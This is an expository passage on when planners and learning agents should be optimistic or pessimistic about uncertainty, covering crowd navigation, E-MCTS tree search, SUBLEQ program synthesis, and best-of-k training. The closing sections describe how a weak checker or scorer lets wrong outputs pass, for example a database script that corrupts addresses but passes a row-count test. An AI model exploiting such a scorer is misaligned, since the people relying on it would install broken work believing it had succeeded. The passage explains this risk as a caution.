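This can happen suddenly when a rule limits the risk of collision. Suppose the planner rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of a collision, and each person near a path adds an independent 1% risk. With five people the risk is $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$, so the robot moves, but a sixth person raises the risk to 5.9% and the robot stays where it is.

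*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect forecasts of each person's movements would not solve the problem. If people approach shoulder to shoulder and the planner treats their paths as fixed, it finds no gap, although in reality they would make room. Because the planner's model is too pessimistic, a larger safety margin makes matters worse.

Trautman's planner forecasts everyone's path together with the robot's. It starts from separate forecasts and multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment. For a pair at distance $d$, the factor is

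$$1 - \alpha e^{-d/2h^2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $h$ the safety margin. Combinations in which two people nearly collide become unlikely, and those in which somebody steps aside remain. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this by having a robot cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator steering the robot. A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution did not make it safer, because evasive moves can themselves be dangerous. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A staff member stayed within a few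 metres of the robot on every run and probably influenced the crowd, although the team kept conditions as similar as possible for all the planners.

### When trying an action corrects the model

An agent that is still learning has a reason to prefer uncertain actions, since trying them corrects its estimates. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with offline learning, where the agent can't make such corrections and so does better to subtract its uncertainty from its estimates than to add it.

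Suppose the delivery company thinks a new route is equally likely to leave 11 minutes or 2. Its average of 6.5 is worse than the bridge's 8, so a planner that considers only the next trip never tries it. Each trial trip loses 1.5 minutes on average. If the trials show which value is right, half the time the company gains 3 minutes on every later trip, for an average gain of 1.5. Ten trials therefore save time on average if more than ten trips remain afterwards.

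Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a later version of the E-MCTS paper, build this into tree search. During training, the search replaces an action's mean result $q$ with

$$q + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the model uncertainty in the $i$-th simulated return, $N$ is the number of returns and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. The usual selection bonus comes on top. Unlike that bonus, the new term does not shrink just because the search visits the action again. All the simulations use the same learned functions, so their errors need not cancel. The term shrinks when the agent gathers real experience. For evaluation, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0, and they suggest a negative $\beta$ for offline learning.

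The method was tested on agents writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. An agent earns 1 if its program passes every test case and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for a nearly correct program. With 16 memory addresses and up to ten steps, there are about a trillion possible states. The harder of the two tasks was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution is six steps long, and there are roughly 16 million sequences of that length.

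Over 15 runs, the optimistic search needed far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero to solve this task. Optimism, like pessimism, depends on a good measure of uncertainty. The search did even better when it counted how often it had seen a program's inputs and outputs rather than the program's complete state, because counting this way directed it toward steps that changed the output.

A second test, Deep Sea, is a grid in which one exact sequence of left and right moves leads to a reward of 1. Every step along that path carries a small penalty, so an agent that avoids early losses turns away from the goal. On a 50-by-50 grid, random moves would find the path about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Ordinary AlphaZero succeeded in only one run, on the smallest grid, because its starting data happened to contain the goal.

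The researchers also tried a MuZero agent that was optimistic when it acted but did not carry uncertainty through the search tree. It solved the 40-by-40 grid in two of five runs and the 50-by-50 grid in none. Carrying uncertainty through the tree made learning much faster, whether or not the agent had the exact rules of the grid.

These were simulated tasks in which a failed attempt wasted only time, whereas a robot learning to walk near a staircase may fall and be too damaged to try again.

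### When one success is enough

In SUBLEQ, the program can discard every failed attempt. So can a search for a formal proof, where a proof checker examines each step, and a search for code with tests good enough to catch any mistake. Taking the maximum is the right rule in these cases, even though it did so badly when chance decided the outcome.

In the earlier example, action 1 gives 10 or −10 and action 2 gives 6 or 4. Suppose the actions are two ways of writing a program, an exact test scores each attempt, and the planner keeps the best of $k$ attempts. Action 2 is better on average for one or two attempts, and action 1 for three or more. With four attempts, the expected maximum is 8.75 for action 1 and about 5.88 for action 2. These figures are correct here, although they were overestimates when the planner had to accept whatever happened. A rule that penalised spread would choose action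 2 and score almost 3 points less on average.

A developer can also train a language model for this kind of use. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ per attempt, ordinary training raises the average of $p_x$. Training for the best of $k$ attempts raises the average of

$$1 - (1 - p_x)^k.$$

The best model for a single attempt can differ from the best model for several attempts. One model might always solve half of the problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model is better, at 50% against 30%. With eight independent attempts and an exact checker, the first still solves 50%, while the second solves $1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$.

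Differentiating the formula shows where such training puts its effort. A small increase in $p_x$ counts in proportion to

$$k(1 - p_x)^{k-1},$$

because an attempt matters only if the other $k-1$ fail. With $k = 8$, the weight is 0.06 for a problem that the model solves half of the time and 7.5 for one that it solves in 1% of attempts.

That emphasis is useful only if the checker is reliable. With the earlier checker, which passes 5% of wrong answers, 83% of the passing answers to the harder problem are wrong. Training for the best of eight would put over a hundred times as much weight on that problem as on the easier one, and would mostly reward wrong answers that pass.

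### Discarding failures, undoing actions and trusting the scorer

The same task can call for optimism or pessimism depending on how the planner carries it out. Suppose an agent writes scripts to reorganise a company's customer database. If it runs them on a copy, and its tests catch every error, it can discard the failures and keep the first script that passes. It should try unusual scripts, since a bad one wastes only computing time.

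If the agent has to work on the live database, every attempt has real consequences, so the average result matters more than the best. If the company has a recent backup, it can undo a mistake, and an uncertain script may still be worth trying for what the agent learns. Without a backup, one failure could destroy the records, so it may be reasonable to penalize uncertainty even though the penalty sometimes rejects a good script.

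Working on a copy does not help if the scorer can rate a plan too highly. Suppose the tests only count the rows in the database. A script that attaches the wrong address to every customer would pass, and the more scripts the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one like that. The company would then install the result, believing the script had worked.
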